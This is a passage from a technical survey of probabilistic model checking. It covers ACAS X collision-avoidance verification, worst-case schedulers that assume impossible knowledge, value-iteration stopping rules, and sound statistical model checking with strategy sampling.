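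In these proofs, the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues remove this restriction by turning the hybrid system into a game. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so in the game the pilot chooses an acceleration first, and the intruder can then change its own any number of times. Their proofs cover every advisory in the safe region and every permitted movement by the intruder, and they give the pilot a winning strategy, a way to respond that always avoids a near-collision.

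The strategy is for the pilot to accelerate at the usual minimum plus the intruder's maximum acceleration. If the minimum is a quarter of gravity and the intruder can reach an eighth, the pilot must accelerate at three eighths of gravity. The guarantee doesn't cover a pilot who hesitates or accelerates at only the usual minimum.

The proofs have other limits. They assume that the intruder's acceleration has a known bound, that the equipped aircraft can exceed that bound, and that the encounter begins inside a safe region. One model lets the intruder manoeuvre vertically and another horizontally, but none allows both at once, and the intruder cannot turn round to chase the equipped aircraft. The proofs also don't measure how dangerous it is to be outside a safe region. A state fails if a near-collision is possible, whether it would take one ordinary turn or a perfectly timed series of manoeuvres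 that has never been flown.

Jeannin and colleagues also assume exact knowledge of both aircraft, and their comparison covers only the points stored in the table. ACAS X interpolates between these points in flight, and the comparison does not guarantee the interpolated advisories.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

The ACAS X table uses a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks that approximate it in a thousandth of the space. But a network can give an unexpected advisory at a point nobody tested. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines network verification with probabilistic model checking. Its networks come from an open-source system loosely modelled on ACAS X.

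The method divides the continuous states into cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every advisory that the network might give there. If there are several, the model treats them as a nondeterministic choice and assumes the worst. Similarly, if a movement outcome could lead from one cell into any of several others, the model assigns all of its probability to the most dangerous one. The method therefore always gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas the 2014 model averaged over neighbouring grid points and could in principle overestimate or underestimate it.

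The bound is only useful if the cells are small in dangerous regions. In a simplified version with a fixed descent rate for the intruder, 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 1. Splitting the cells in those regions until there were 8.9 million reduced the bound to 0.0305. For the full model, the calculation took about ten days and proved that the near-collision probability is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

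That is almost 90 times the highest figure from 2014, but the models are too different for a direct comparison. The pilot in the 2021 model accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time, and the aircraft may start with much steeper climbs and descents. But the intruder behaves much as it did in 2014. Each second, it is equally likely to accelerate up by an eighth of gravity, down by the same amount, or not at all. This produces nearly the same random drift, so the criticism by Cleaveland and colleagues applies here too.

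### How ACAS X gained approval

Model checking and proofs played a supporting role in the approval of ACAS X. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, developers rely mainly on simulation and flight tests. For the simulated encounters, researchers fitted statistical models to nine months of radar tracks from across much of the United States. These models can represent links that independent drift leaves out, such as an air traffic controller directing both aircraft. Tuning the table took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment. (A later section covers simulation methods that search for likely failures.)

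The approved system also has to work with imperfect sensors, whereas the 2014 analysis gave the table the true state. ACAS X assigns probabilities to the possible states and uses them to weight an average of the table's values. Stroeve and colleagues found in simulations that sensor errors and variation between pilots can change the timing and type of advisories, and therefore the probability of a near-collision.

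During development, test pilots flew 279 scripted encounters with ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. Airline pilots and others who fly routinely then used it in normal traffic for nine months. The flights revealed problems in the alerts and in the tracking of other aircraft. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published a joint specification, including the program code, and the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an order to tell manufacturers how to build compliant equipment.

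After approval, regulators and researchers continue monitoring by collecting the records that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they issue an advisory to manoeuvre. Each record contains the advisory and information about the intruder. The response probability of 0.56 came from such data. Anyone repeating the 2014 analysis could use these records to replace the assumed 1/6 with measured responses, separately for parallel approaches and for advisories that reverse the aircraft's vertical direction.

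## When the worst case assumes impossible knowledge

A strategy in an MDP can depend on everything in the model's history, including hidden faults and private coin tosses. In the section on uncertain readings, this made a robot with a poor sensor look perfect. When a pedestrian or some other adversary makes the open choices, it can instead make the system look worse than it is, because the worst case may be one that nobody could bring about.

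### A pedestrian who knows which side is blind

Suppose the crossing robot's detector normally never misses, but on one approach in ten it is blind on one side, with left and right equally likely. The person always steps out and chooses which side. The robot hits them only if they choose the blind side.

The model first draws the fault and then lets the person choose:

| Fault | Probability | Worst choice | Collision probability after that choice |
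|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Either side | 0 |
| Blind on the left | 0.05 | Left | 1 |
| Blind on the right | 0.05 | Right | 1 |

The worst-case probability is therefore 0.1. But the strategy that achieves it goes left in one state and right in another, and a pedestrian who doesn't know about the fault can't tell these states apart, so they have to choose in the same way in all three rows. Always going left gives 0.05, and so does always going right or tossing a coin. If the detector has $k$ sides that are equally likely to be blind, the worst case stays at 0.1 for a pedestrian who knows which side is blind but falls to $0.1/k$ for one who doesn't, so the MDP overstates the risk by a factor of $k$.

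As with uncertain readings, the all-seeing figure is still an upper bound, so a robot that passes on it meets the requirement, at least in the model. A failure is harder to interpret. If one of ten sides is blind in 5 approaches out of 10,000, the all-seeing figure is 0.0005, which fails the delivery company's limit of 0.0001, but the realistic figure is 0.00005, which would pass.

The strategy that the model checker returns as a counterexample may also be impossible to carry out. In *Sobre la verificación automática de autómatas probabilistas distribuidos con información parcial*, Giro (2010) calls such behaviours fictitious and points out that every counterexample to a correct system may be fictitious. An engineer can look for them by checking whether the strategy ever acts differently in two situations that look the same to the agent.

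Assuming impossible knowledge sometimes gives a realistic result. Suppose the fault lasts all day and the same person meets the robot twice. If they go left the first time and right the second, they get hit with probability $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$, the same as if they had known about the fault from the start. If each approach has a new, independent fault, the probability of a collision in two approaches is 0.19 for a person who can see the faults and 0.0975 for one who can't. The probability therefore depends on how long a fault lasts as well as who can see it.

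### Strategies made of local strategies

The standard example is even simpler. One man tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses heads or tails. In an MDP that contains both men, the guesser's worst-case probability of being right is 1, although the true figure is one half. Giro and D'Argenio's *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* credits Segala with first noticing the problem, in his 1995 doctoral thesis.

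A worst-case analysis can make a correct design look worthless if it assumes an adversary that sees the whole state. In the dining cryptographers protocol, a group finds out whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning which one. The members toss coins, and the protocol protects the payer only if the coins stay hidden from any adversary. The whole state includes the coins, so the protocol fails to protect the payer under this assumption.

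The natural remedy is to give each component of the system its own strategy, which depends only on what that component can observe. If $h$ is the history and $h|_i$ is the part of it that component $i$ can read, a distributed strategy has the form

$$\sigma(h) = \sigma_1(h|_1) \times \sigma_2(h|_2) \times \dots \times \sigma_n(h|_n).$$

The product means that the components randomise independently given their histories. In the coin example, the guesser's history is the same after heads as after tails, so the guess is right half the time. In the robot example, the person's history does not include the fault, and the maximum is 0.05.

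This definition still leaves a gap when components take turns and a strategy chooses their order. *Partial Order Reduction for Probabilistic Systems Assuming Distributed Schedulers* (Giro and D'Argenio, 2009) describes a coin-tosser, an attacker and two bystanders, A and B, each of whom sends a signal that the attacker can see. Neither bystander knows how the coin landed. But if the strategy that picks the order can depend on the coin, it can let A go first after heads and B after tails. The attacker can then use the order of the signals to guess the result correctly every time. Strongly distributed strategies prevent this by requiring that the order of two components never depend on something hidden from both of them.

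### Why no program can compute the realistic worst case

In 2007, Giro and D'Argenio proved that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a set of states under distributed strategies, or even approximate it to a chosen accuracy. Their proof uses a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that reads a list of symbols and changes state at random after each one, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. The question is how likely the machine is to reach its accepting state given the best possible list.

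Madani, Hanks and Condon, whose work also underlies the undecidability of POMDPs, showed that no algorithm can answer this question in general. For any small $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can reliably separate automata that accept some list with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ from automata that accept no list with probability above $\varepsilon$. Roughly, a designer can build an automaton that is likely to accept a list only if it records a complete run of some computer program. Deciding whether such a list exists then means deciding whether the program ever halts.

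Giro and D'Argenio turn the automaton into a system with two components:

1. Component A holds the automaton's state. It reads the current symbol and moves at random, so it has no open choices.
2. Component B picks the next symbol but cannot see A's state. B's own history contains nothing random, so a deterministic strategy for B is simply a list of symbols fixed in advance.
3. Randomising does not help B. Over any fixed number of steps, a random choice gives an average of what the separate options give, and the best option is at least as good as the average.

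The highest probability under distributed strategies therefore equals the highest probability of acceptance. A program that could approximate the first could also approximate the second, which is impossible. Because of the gap between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 0.49, while always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

If B could see A's state, the problem would be an ordinary MDP, with finitely many memoryless strategies to compare. Without seeing it, B may need an arbitrarily long list of actions. Giro shows that a program can try every deterministic strategy for any fixed amount of memory, but no program can compute how much memory is enough to get within a given distance of the true maximum.

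For a POMDP, an algorithm can decide whether some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1. Giro proves that no algorithm can do so for distributed strategies, even with only two components that each see part of the system. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle with numbered tiles that each have one word on the upper half and another on the lower half. The question is whether some row of tiles spells the same text along the top and the bottom. In Giro's system, one component secretly chooses "upper" or "lower" and spells out that half of a random row. A second component sees only the tile numbers and passes them to a third, which sees only the letters and must report which half the text came from. If the puzzle has no solution, the letters and numbers together always determine the answer. If it has a solution, that row produces the same letters and numbers in both cases,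 so the third component will sometimes be wrong. A program that could decide whether the components can always succeed would therefore also solve the puzzle, and no program can do that for every set of tiles.

### What remains computable

Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2010), in *Model Checking Concurrent Programs with Nondeterminism and Randomization*, study a close relative of distributed strategies, in which a component also notices when another one has moved. Together with Giro's results, their work gives this picture:

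| Question, if each component sees only part of the state | Is there an algorithm? |
|---|---|
| What is the highest probability of a collision, with no limit on the number of steps? | No, not even approximately |
| What is it if the components have a fixed amount of memory? | Yes, but NP-hard even with no memory |
| Is a collision possible at all? | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Can some strategy make a collision certain? | Yes, if at most one component has open choices |

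Limiting the number of steps also makes the first question computable, because each component then has only finitely many histories to plan for.

The third question is no harder than it is for all-seeing strategies, because if any path leads to a collision, components that know nothing can still follow it by chance. For the same reason, limiting what components can observe never helps to prove that an event is impossible.

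With one open component, the problem is essentially a POMDP, and answering the fourth question takes doubly exponential time in the size of the program. With several open components, the question is undecidable under Giro's definition, and Chadha and colleagues left its decidability unresolved under theirs.

Giro's proof that the second question is NP-hard uses two components that cannot communicate. One receives a random clause of a logical formula and picks a part of it to make true, and the other receives a random variable and picks its value. Their choices can be guaranteed never to conflict only if the formula has a solution.

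None of this is an obstacle for the crossing robot, because only the person has an open choice and makes it just once, which leaves $k$ deterministic strategies to compare. The theorems matter for systems such as a fleet of robots that exchange messages for hours, each with private sensor data.

For larger systems, Giro offers two partial methods. The first computes an overestimate of the failure probability, which proves the system safe if it is within the limit. Giro and D'Argenio introduced this method in *On the verification of Probabilistic I/O Automata with unspecified rates*. The second searches through memoryless distributed strategies, and the components could really produce any failure it finds. If the overestimate is above the limit but the search finds no strategy that exceeds it, the two methods don't settle whether the system is safe. Giro and D'Argenio's 2009 report adds a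 way to shrink the model by leaving out redundant orderings of independent moves. For some systems this also removes some of the fictitious behaviours, so an ordinary model checker returns a lower but still valid upper bound on the risk.

### Strategies that foresee random events

Some strategies use information that does not yet exist in the real world. A stochastic automaton is a model with timers that run out after random delays. In the usual semantics, the model draws each delay when the timer starts and stores it in the state, so a strategy can read it before the timer runs out.

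*A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two timers that start together. Each has a delay drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the strategy must bet on which will finish first. If it can read the delays, it wins with probability 1, and otherwise with probability one half. In another example, only one delay has been drawn when the strategy must choose. The strategy wins with probability three quarters if it bets on that timer when its delay is at most one half and on the other timer otherwise.

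The crossing robot could have the same problem. Suppose its camera restarts during one of the ten seconds of an approach, each equally likely, and the person has to decide at the beginning which second to spend in the road. They have a 0.1 chance of picking the second when the camera is off. If the model draws the restart time at the beginning and stores it, the worst-case probability is 1, because the person's choice can depend on the stored time.

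Hartmanns, Hermanns and Krčál (2016) trace some overly pessimistic results to this kind of foresight in *Schedulers are no Prophets*. They found that an earlier remedy still allowed it, and even let strategies change the future, so they proposed a new semantics that rules out both. For models that do not interact with anything outside, D'Argenio and colleagues use a simpler method. They hide the stored delays from the strategy, but the best strategy may then need memory, as in a POMDP.

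An ordinary MDP draws the next state only after the strategy has chosen an action, so the strategy can foresee a random value only if the engineer stores it in a variable beforehand. Similarly, the strategy can use a present secret, such as the blind side, only if the model draws it before the choice. If the person chooses a side first and the model draws the fault afterwards, PRISM returns 0.05 without any special method. This works as long as nothing the person sees before choosing depends on the fault. If a robot with a blind side also drives more slowly, for example, the model has to draw the fault before the person chooses.

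### Strategies that postpone for ever

The fairness assumptions from earlier sections are meant to exclude another kind of unrealistic strategy, which postpones some component's turn for ever. Crouzen, Hahn and colleagues show in *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms* that the usual assumptions are too weak once faults are random. In their example, each node in a network repeatedly asks its neighbours for their distances from a root node and updates its own. If one node takes every turn, the others never find their distances, so the worst-case probability of success is 0.

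Without faults, the algorithm succeeds as long as every node acts infinitely often. Suppose each update has some chance of storing a wrong value. A strategy can wait until a node has the right distance, then keep giving that node turns until a fault makes its distance wrong. With probability 1, a fault eventually does, and the other nodes then get their turns. The strategy is therefore fair, but the nodes are never all correct at once, so the worst-case probability of success is again 0.

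Crouzen and colleagues therefore limit the number of steps that can pass between a node's turns. They apply this limit to an algorithm that five nodes use to elect a leader, with a 10% chance of a fault at each step, and compute the long-run share of time that the network has exactly one leader.

| Order of turns | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Each node acts again after 3 to 7 steps | 0.128 | 0.891 |
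| Each node acts again after 4 to 6 steps | 0.336 | 0.848 |
| Fixed rotation, in any order | 0.764 | 0.780 |
| A random node at every step | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The random order, often an unstated assumption in simulators, gives a single, reassuring number. It allows long delays, since a given node waits more than seven steps about 21% of the time, but it is no more likely to delay the node whose turn would help most than any other node.

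The 0.128, by contrast, is probably lower than the realistic minimum, though the table does not show by how much. A bound on waiting times limits how long a strategy can delay a node, but not what information the strategy can use. The worst strategy can still choose the order in which nodes act based on every node's memory and every random fault. The bounds are meant to represent clocks that run at slightly different speeds, and those speeds do not depend on which nodes are leaders.

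Bounded fairness also makes the model much larger, because each state has to record how long ago every node acted. With five nodes and a maximum wait of seven steps, Crouzen and colleagues estimate that the model could grow by a factor of about $7^6 \approx 118{,}000$, although some combinations of waiting times cannot occur.

### Measuring how much the open choices matter

The gap between the minimum and maximum shows how far the open choices can move an average or a probability, but not how this effect compares with the variation caused by chance. Piribauer (2024) proposes a score for this comparison in *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes*.

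The variance of a random quantity is half the expected squared difference between two independent runs. Let $V_{\max}$ be the highest variance that any single strategy can produce. The demonic variance, $V_{\text{dem}}$, is the highest value of the same expression if the two runs may follow different strategies. It is always between $V_{\max}$ and $2V_{\max}$, so the score

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{V_{\text{dem}} - V_{\max}}{V_{\max}}$$

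lies between 0 and 1. A Markov chain has a score of 0, and a model with choices but no randomness has a score of 1.

Suppose a delivery takes 2 or 4 minutes, equally likely, if pedestrians keep out of the way, and 6 or 8 minutes, equally likely, if they don't. The means are 3 and 7 and the variance is 1 in both cases. For two runs with different strategies, Piribauer's formula gives

$$V_{\text{dem}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1 + (7-3)^2\right) = 9.$$

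A single strategy achieves the maximum, $V_{\max} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(7-3)^2 = 5$, by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two behaviours. The score is $(9-5)/5 = 0.8$, so delivery times depend mostly on the pedestrians.

In Piribauer's example, two versions of a communication protocol have the same range of expected processing times, from 1 to 3, and the same maximum variance, 4. Their demonic variances are 4 and 5, so their scores are 0 and 0.25. Piribauer prefers the first version because large differences in processing time between nodes require buffering and can cause lost messages.

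The score is of little use for rare events. Suppose a collision counts as 1 and a safe run as 0, and the collision probability is between 0 and 0.1 depending on what the person does. The highest variance for one strategy is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Two runs differ most, on average, if both use the most dangerous strategy, so the demonic variance is also 0.09 and the score is 0, even though the person alone decides whether there is any risk. The score is also 0 for every other yes-or-no event whose probability can be 0 but never exceeds one half. Another problem is that the score ranges over all-seeing strategies, so the influence it measures for the open choices can be one that no real agent has.

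### Hide, assume or report

An engineer who suspects that a worst case depends on impossible knowledge can hide information from the strategy by drawing random values later or by using a POMDP. But the result can be wrong if people could find out what was hidden. For example, if the blind detector shows a red warning light on the side that has failed, the right figure for the crossing is 0.1, not 0.05.

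Assigning probabilities to the choices also removes the excess knowledge, but may understate the collision risk. Suppose the detector is blind on the left in 7% of approaches and on the right in 3%. A model in which people choose a side by tossing a coin gives a collision probability of 0.05. People who always step out on the left, perhaps because there is a bus stop there, are hit with probability 0.07, even though they know nothing about the fault.

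Giro gives a more extreme example. A device receives numbers from 1 to 10 and sends a message once it has seen a 1 followed by a 2. The channel loses 5% of messages. An engineer who assumes that the numbers are random will conclude that the pair eventually appears and the message arrives with probability 0.95. But a real source might repeatedly count down from 9, in which case the device would never send the message.

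The remaining option is to report both ends of the gap. For the detector with uneven faults, these are 0.07, which an uninformed person can bring about, and 0.1, which nobody can exceed. The robot passes if the company's limit is above 0.1 and fails if it is below 0.07, whatever pedestrians know. If the limit is in between, say 0.08, the company would have to find out whether people at the crossing can tell which side is blind.

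## Computing the result: exhaustive calculation and simulation

A program can calculate the value of every state, as value iteration does, or simulate many runs and count the collisions. Calculation covers every strategy but normally needs the whole model in memory. Simulation needs very little memory, but each run follows only one strategy.

### How states multiply

A model of several agents needs a state for every combination of the agents' own states. One robot with 100 states is trivial to check, but two such robots have 10,000 combinations, and five have $100^5$, or ten billion. Value iteration stores a value for each state. At 8 bytes per value, one set of values for five robots would take 80 gigabytes, and the transition table would take far more.

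*Digging for Decision Trees* (Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns, 2024) models trucks that carry material from shovels to dumps in an open-pit mine, to find the dispatching rule that moves the most material per shift. Exhaustive checking was infeasible even for small mines. The fixed length of the shift makes checking harder because the available algorithm divides the remaining time into many small steps and needs extra states for each.

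Symbolic storage can help if the model is regular. The program stores sets of states and tables of probabilities as diagrams of yes-or-no questions, keeping one copy of identical parts. For example, if each of 30 robots either has a fault or does not, there are about a billion combinations. The diagram for the set in which at least one robot has a fault needs only 30 questions, one per robot, because it can stop at the first yes.

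*Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (Henriques, Martins and colleagues, 2012) shows how much PRISM's running time depends on the model. PRISM took 1.6 seconds on a highly symmetrical handshake protocol for wireless networks. For two robots that have to meet on a 50 × 50 grid with irregular safe areas, it took between 21 minutes and an hour, and on a 75 × 75 grid it did not finish within the time limit.

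Abstraction merges states. If the five robots are interchangeable, the model only needs to record how many are in each of the 100 states, which cuts ten billion combinations to about 92 million without changing the answer. Coarser merging does affect the answer. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) sorts a car's distance and speed into boxes. As with the cells in the aircraft study, this adds many nondeterministic choices to the model, because which box comes next is left open and the calculation uses the worst case.

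Compositional checking uses assume-guarantee statements, like the earlier one about the camera, to avoid building the combined model. Suppose the camera model has 1,000 states and the robot model has 10,000, so the combined model could have up to ten million. The engineer checks the camera alone, and then checks the robot model plus one bit that records whether the camera has had a fault, which has only about 20,000 states. This second check uses no information about the camera except its reliability, so the result may greatly understate how safe the robot is. Finding an assumption that is both strong enough and true can also take several attempts.

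Partial exploration builds only the states that runs are likely to visit. Suppose a robot can take up to a thousand readings, each missing the person with probability 0.1. Only one run in a million misses six times in a row. The program can leave out the states after the sixth miss and calculate the answer twice, counting the missing states first as collisions and then as safe. The two answers differ by at most 0.000001. If the model has open choices, the chance of leaving the explored part has to be small under every strategy. The tool PET uses this method, which Andriushchenko and colleagues class as a hybrid of calculation and simulation.

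### Stopping too early

Even if the model fits in memory, value iteration can stop too early. Suppose that in each step a robot collides with probability 0.0000005, finishes its job with the same probability, and otherwise stays in the same state. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true probability that the robot eventually collides is 0.5.

Value iteration starts at 0 and reaches 0.0000005 after one round. If the program stops when a value changes by less than 0.000001, it stops there. The robot would then pass the delivery company's limit of 0.0001 even though it collides in half of its runs.

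Some programs divide the change by the new value and stop when this *relative* change falls below one in a million. That works better here, but the program still stops halfway to the true value. After about 693,000 rounds, the value is 0.25 and each further round adds 0.00000025, a millionth of 0.25.

A model like this is plausible. If one step is a tenth of a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, and a robot might well go that long between important events. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) describes stopping rules based on small changes as formally unsound. These rules measure how fast the values are changing, and the values can change slowly either because they are close to the answer or because they converge slowly on that model.

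### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration calculates an upper value for each state as well as a lower one. The program first finds the states whose value is certainly 0 or certainly 1 and fixes them. Every other state starts with a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, and both go through the usual update in each round. For the slow robot, the bounds develop like this:

| Rounds | Lower bound | Upper bound |
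|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000005 | 0.9999995 |
| 693,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6.9 million | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The first row is correct but useless, and an engineer who sees it knows that the calculation has hardly begun. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the same idea to probabilities known only within a range. In every round, it uses the worst probabilities in that range, once for the lower values and once for the upper ones.

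The upper bound can get stuck if an agent can wait. Suppose a pedestrian can *wait*, which changes nothing, or *cross*, which leads to a collision with probability 0.3. The highest collision probability is 0.3, but $x = 1$ also satisfies the equation $x = \max(x, 0.3)$, so an upper bound that starts at 1 stays there. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) traces the same problem in games to sets of states whose values depend only on each other. In an MDP, the usual remedy is to merge each such set into one state and keep only the actions that can leave it.

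*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) avoids the merging. Its algorithm runs ordinary value iteration for a while, adds a small margin to the result, and uses one more update to test whether this guess is an upper bound. If no value rises, the guess is proved to be an upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm continues iterating and tries again later.

The four-state example from the first section, whose true value is 0.75, shows how this works. After 24 rounds, *start* and *decide* both have the value 0.749093. With a margin of 0.001, the guess is 0.750093 for both. One update lowers *decide* to $0.6 \times 0.750093 + 0.3 = 0.750056$ and leaves *start* unchanged. Neither value has risen, so the answer is between 0.749093 and 0.750093. The method also works for the waiting pedestrian, since a guess of 0.301 does not rise. For the slow robot, the method rejects a first guess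 of 0.0000015 because it rises at once to about 0.000002.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gets its bounds by also tracking the runs that are still undecided. After one step of the slow robot, 0.0000005 of runs have collided and 0.999999 are back where they started. The value therefore satisfies $x = 0.0000005 + 0.999999x$, which gives 0.5 straight away. In larger models, the undecided runs are spread over many states. The same reasoning then gives a value for each of these states, and the program uses the smallest and largest values to get a lower and an upper bound. If there are open choices, it also has to check that its chosen actions would still be the best under the new bound. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists interval, optimistic and sound value iteration as the most important related methods.

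### Estimating by simulation

Statistical model checking generates random runs of the model, checks the requirement on each, and reports the fraction that meet it, with a confidence interval. It stores only the current state and a few counts. The number of runs depends on the precision the engineer wants, not the number of states, so five robots with ten billion joint states need no more runs than one robot.

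Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, examine whether the intervals mean what they claim. They call a method sound if, at 95% confidence, at least 95% of its intervals contain the true value, *whatever* the true value is. Many textbook methods reach 95% only on average over all possible values. This includes the Wilson interval, which an earlier section applied to counts of pedestrians. (For 10 people stepping out in 200, the sound Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.024 to 0.090 instead of 0.027 to 0.090, so the robot still passes.)

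To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the Okamoto bound (Hoeffding's inequality for yes-or-no events) requires 18,445 simulation runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval is also sound and never needs more than 9,701.

Five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs in advance used a sound method by default. Of the ten that let the user fix the precision instead, only two did. Most of the others keep simulating until the confidence interval is narrow enough, so a chance streak of similar outcomes can make them stop too early. Suppose the true collision probability is 0.05 and a tool starts checking its interval after ten runs. With probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$, none of those runs contains a collision. The textbook interval then has zero width, and the tool stops and reports a probability of exactly 0.

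Average costs are harder to estimate than probabilities because a single rare run can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues give an example in which an outcome with a chance of about one in a thousand determines the average. They took 500 runs at a time and calculated the usual 95% interval from each set. Only about 39% of these intervals contained the true average, which is roughly the chance that 500 runs include the rare outcome.

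If a quantity that adds up over a run, such as energy use, has a known maximum, Budde and colleagues recommend an inequality by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, whose intervals are never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. Energy use has no such maximum if a robot may retry a task any number of times. They prove that a two-sided guarantee is still possible for every finite Markov chain, but even for a five-state example the calculation would have to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps. Their practical method therefore gives only a lower bound on the average, which can show that a robot uses too much energy but not that it uses little enough.

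For very small probabilities, plain simulation needs too many runs, which is a matter for the next section.

### Simulating a model with open choices

A simulated pedestrian at "three misses" must either step out or wait, so the simulator needs a strategy for choosing. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, point out that many tools pick among the available actions with equal probability without telling the user. The resulting estimate can be far below the worst-case probability. If a collision happens only when ten two-way choices all go the wrong way, the worst-case probability is 1, but the simulator reports $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001. The confidence interval around that figure may be sound, but it doesn't bound the worst-case probability.

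Simulating every strategy is seldom possible. At 9,701 runs each, the billion or so memoryless strategies for 30 two-way choices would take about ten trillion runs, or four months of work at a million runs per second. The remedies give different kinds of answer to the question of how high the collision probability can be:

| Method | Result for the worst case |
|---|---|
| Sample strategies at random | An example: the worst case is at least this bad |
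| Learn a bad strategy | An example, usually a worse one |
| Learn the transition probabilities, then calculate | An upper bound, with a stated confidence |
| Assume that some states are always safer | An upper bound if the assumption is true, otherwise an example |

### Sampling strategies at random

A table with an action for every state would use up the memory that simulation saves. Lightweight strategy sampling replaces the table with a single 32-bit number. Whenever a run reaches a choice, the program joins this number to the current state, applies a fixed formula called a hash function, and uses the output to pick an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so each number represents a complete memoryless strategy.

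The program then has to find the worst strategy in its sample without wasting runs on harmless ones. It can start with 1,024 strategies and ten runs for each, discard the half with the fewest collisions, double the runs for the rest, and repeat. After ten rounds and about 100,000 runs, one strategy is left.

When a strategy is selected because it had the most collisions in simulation, those runs overstate its collision probability. If 1,000 strategies all have a collision probability of 0.1 and each gets 100 runs, the highest observed rate will be about 0.2 by chance. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore evaluate the selected strategies with new runs. They also make the confidence intervals wide enough that, with the stated confidence, all of them contain the true values.

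Whether the sample includes a very bad strategy depends on how common such strategies are. If ten specific choices out of the 30 have to go wrong, one strategy in 1,024 is bad enough, and a sample of 1,000 includes one with a probability of about 62%. If all 30 have to go wrong, the chance is about one in a million. Budde and colleagues make the same point in their study of the mine: sampling usually fails when many decisions must each go exactly one way. The engineer also cannot tell from the results how likely the sample was to include a very bad strategy, since calculating that is about as hard as the original problem.

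The mine study improves the odds by letting strategies see only selected variables. If the 30 states with choices then look alike in groups of three, only 1,024 strategies remain. Hiding variables can also remove strategies that rely on impossible knowledge, which the previous section discussed, but hiding the wrong variables may also remove the worst realistic strategy.

D'Argenio and colleagues use strategy sampling for requirements with several objectives, such as a short journey and a low collision probability for a delivery robot. They aim to find the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs that no strategy can improve in one objective without worsening another. They tested 40 problems and sampled fewer than 10,000 strategies in each experiment. The last column below gives the factor by which the trade-offs they found would have to improve to cover the whole true front, so 1 is perfect.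 The ranges span different versions of the method.

| Problem | States | Exhaustive calculation | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt, small | 2,400 | 0.4 s | 1.7–3.5 s | 1.02–1.34 |
| Treasure hunt, large | 26.1 million | More than an hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.3–18.7 |
| Carrying breakable bottles | 40.6 million | More than an hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
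| Fruit tree | 2.7 billion | More than an hour | 2.7–11 s | Unknown |

Sampling is fast on all of these models, but that doesn't mean it is accurate. In the bottle problem, some of the best trade-offs are at least 40 times better than any that sampling found. In the fruit-tree problem, the true front is unknown, so the sampled front can't be compared with it. The sampled front is a valid bound on one side, because real strategies achieve its trade-offs. Finitely many samples can't give a bound on the other side, because they may miss a better strategy.

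### Learning a bad strategy

Henriques and colleagues use simulation results to guide the search for a harmful strategy. Their program starts by picking actions with equal probability and simulates a few thousand runs. For each state and action, it counts how many of the runs that used that action ended in the bad event. It then raises the probability of the most harmful action in each state and simulates again. Each update keeps part of the old strategy so that no action's probability falls to zero. After tens of rounds, the program selects the most harmful action in every state and tests the resulting strategy with ordinary statistical model checking.

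This was tested on a group of processes that take turns using a shared resource. One process has a bug that sometimes lets it use the resource while another process is using it. The true worst-case probability of such a clash is 0.988, regardless of the number of processes.

| Processes | States, roughly | Time | Probability under the strategy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^4$ | 98 s | 0.9825 |
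| 30 | $10^{10}$ | 497 s | 0.9859 |
| 100 | $10^{31}$ | 6,724 s | 0.9869 |

The method works here because only a few of the choices matter. In one version of a network protocol, PRISM took four and a half hours to calculate a worst case of 0.93, while the learning program took 69 seconds to show that it was above 0.9. But on large models with random connections and no structure, the learning program's best strategies after five hours typically reached a probability of around 20%, when more than 60% was possible.

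If the program finds a strategy that exceeds the limit, the system fails the requirement, up to the small error of the final test. If it finds none, it starts again from scratch, and after several failures it returns "probably true". The number of attempts for an error of at most $\eta$ is

$$T = \frac{\log \eta}{\log(1-p)},$$

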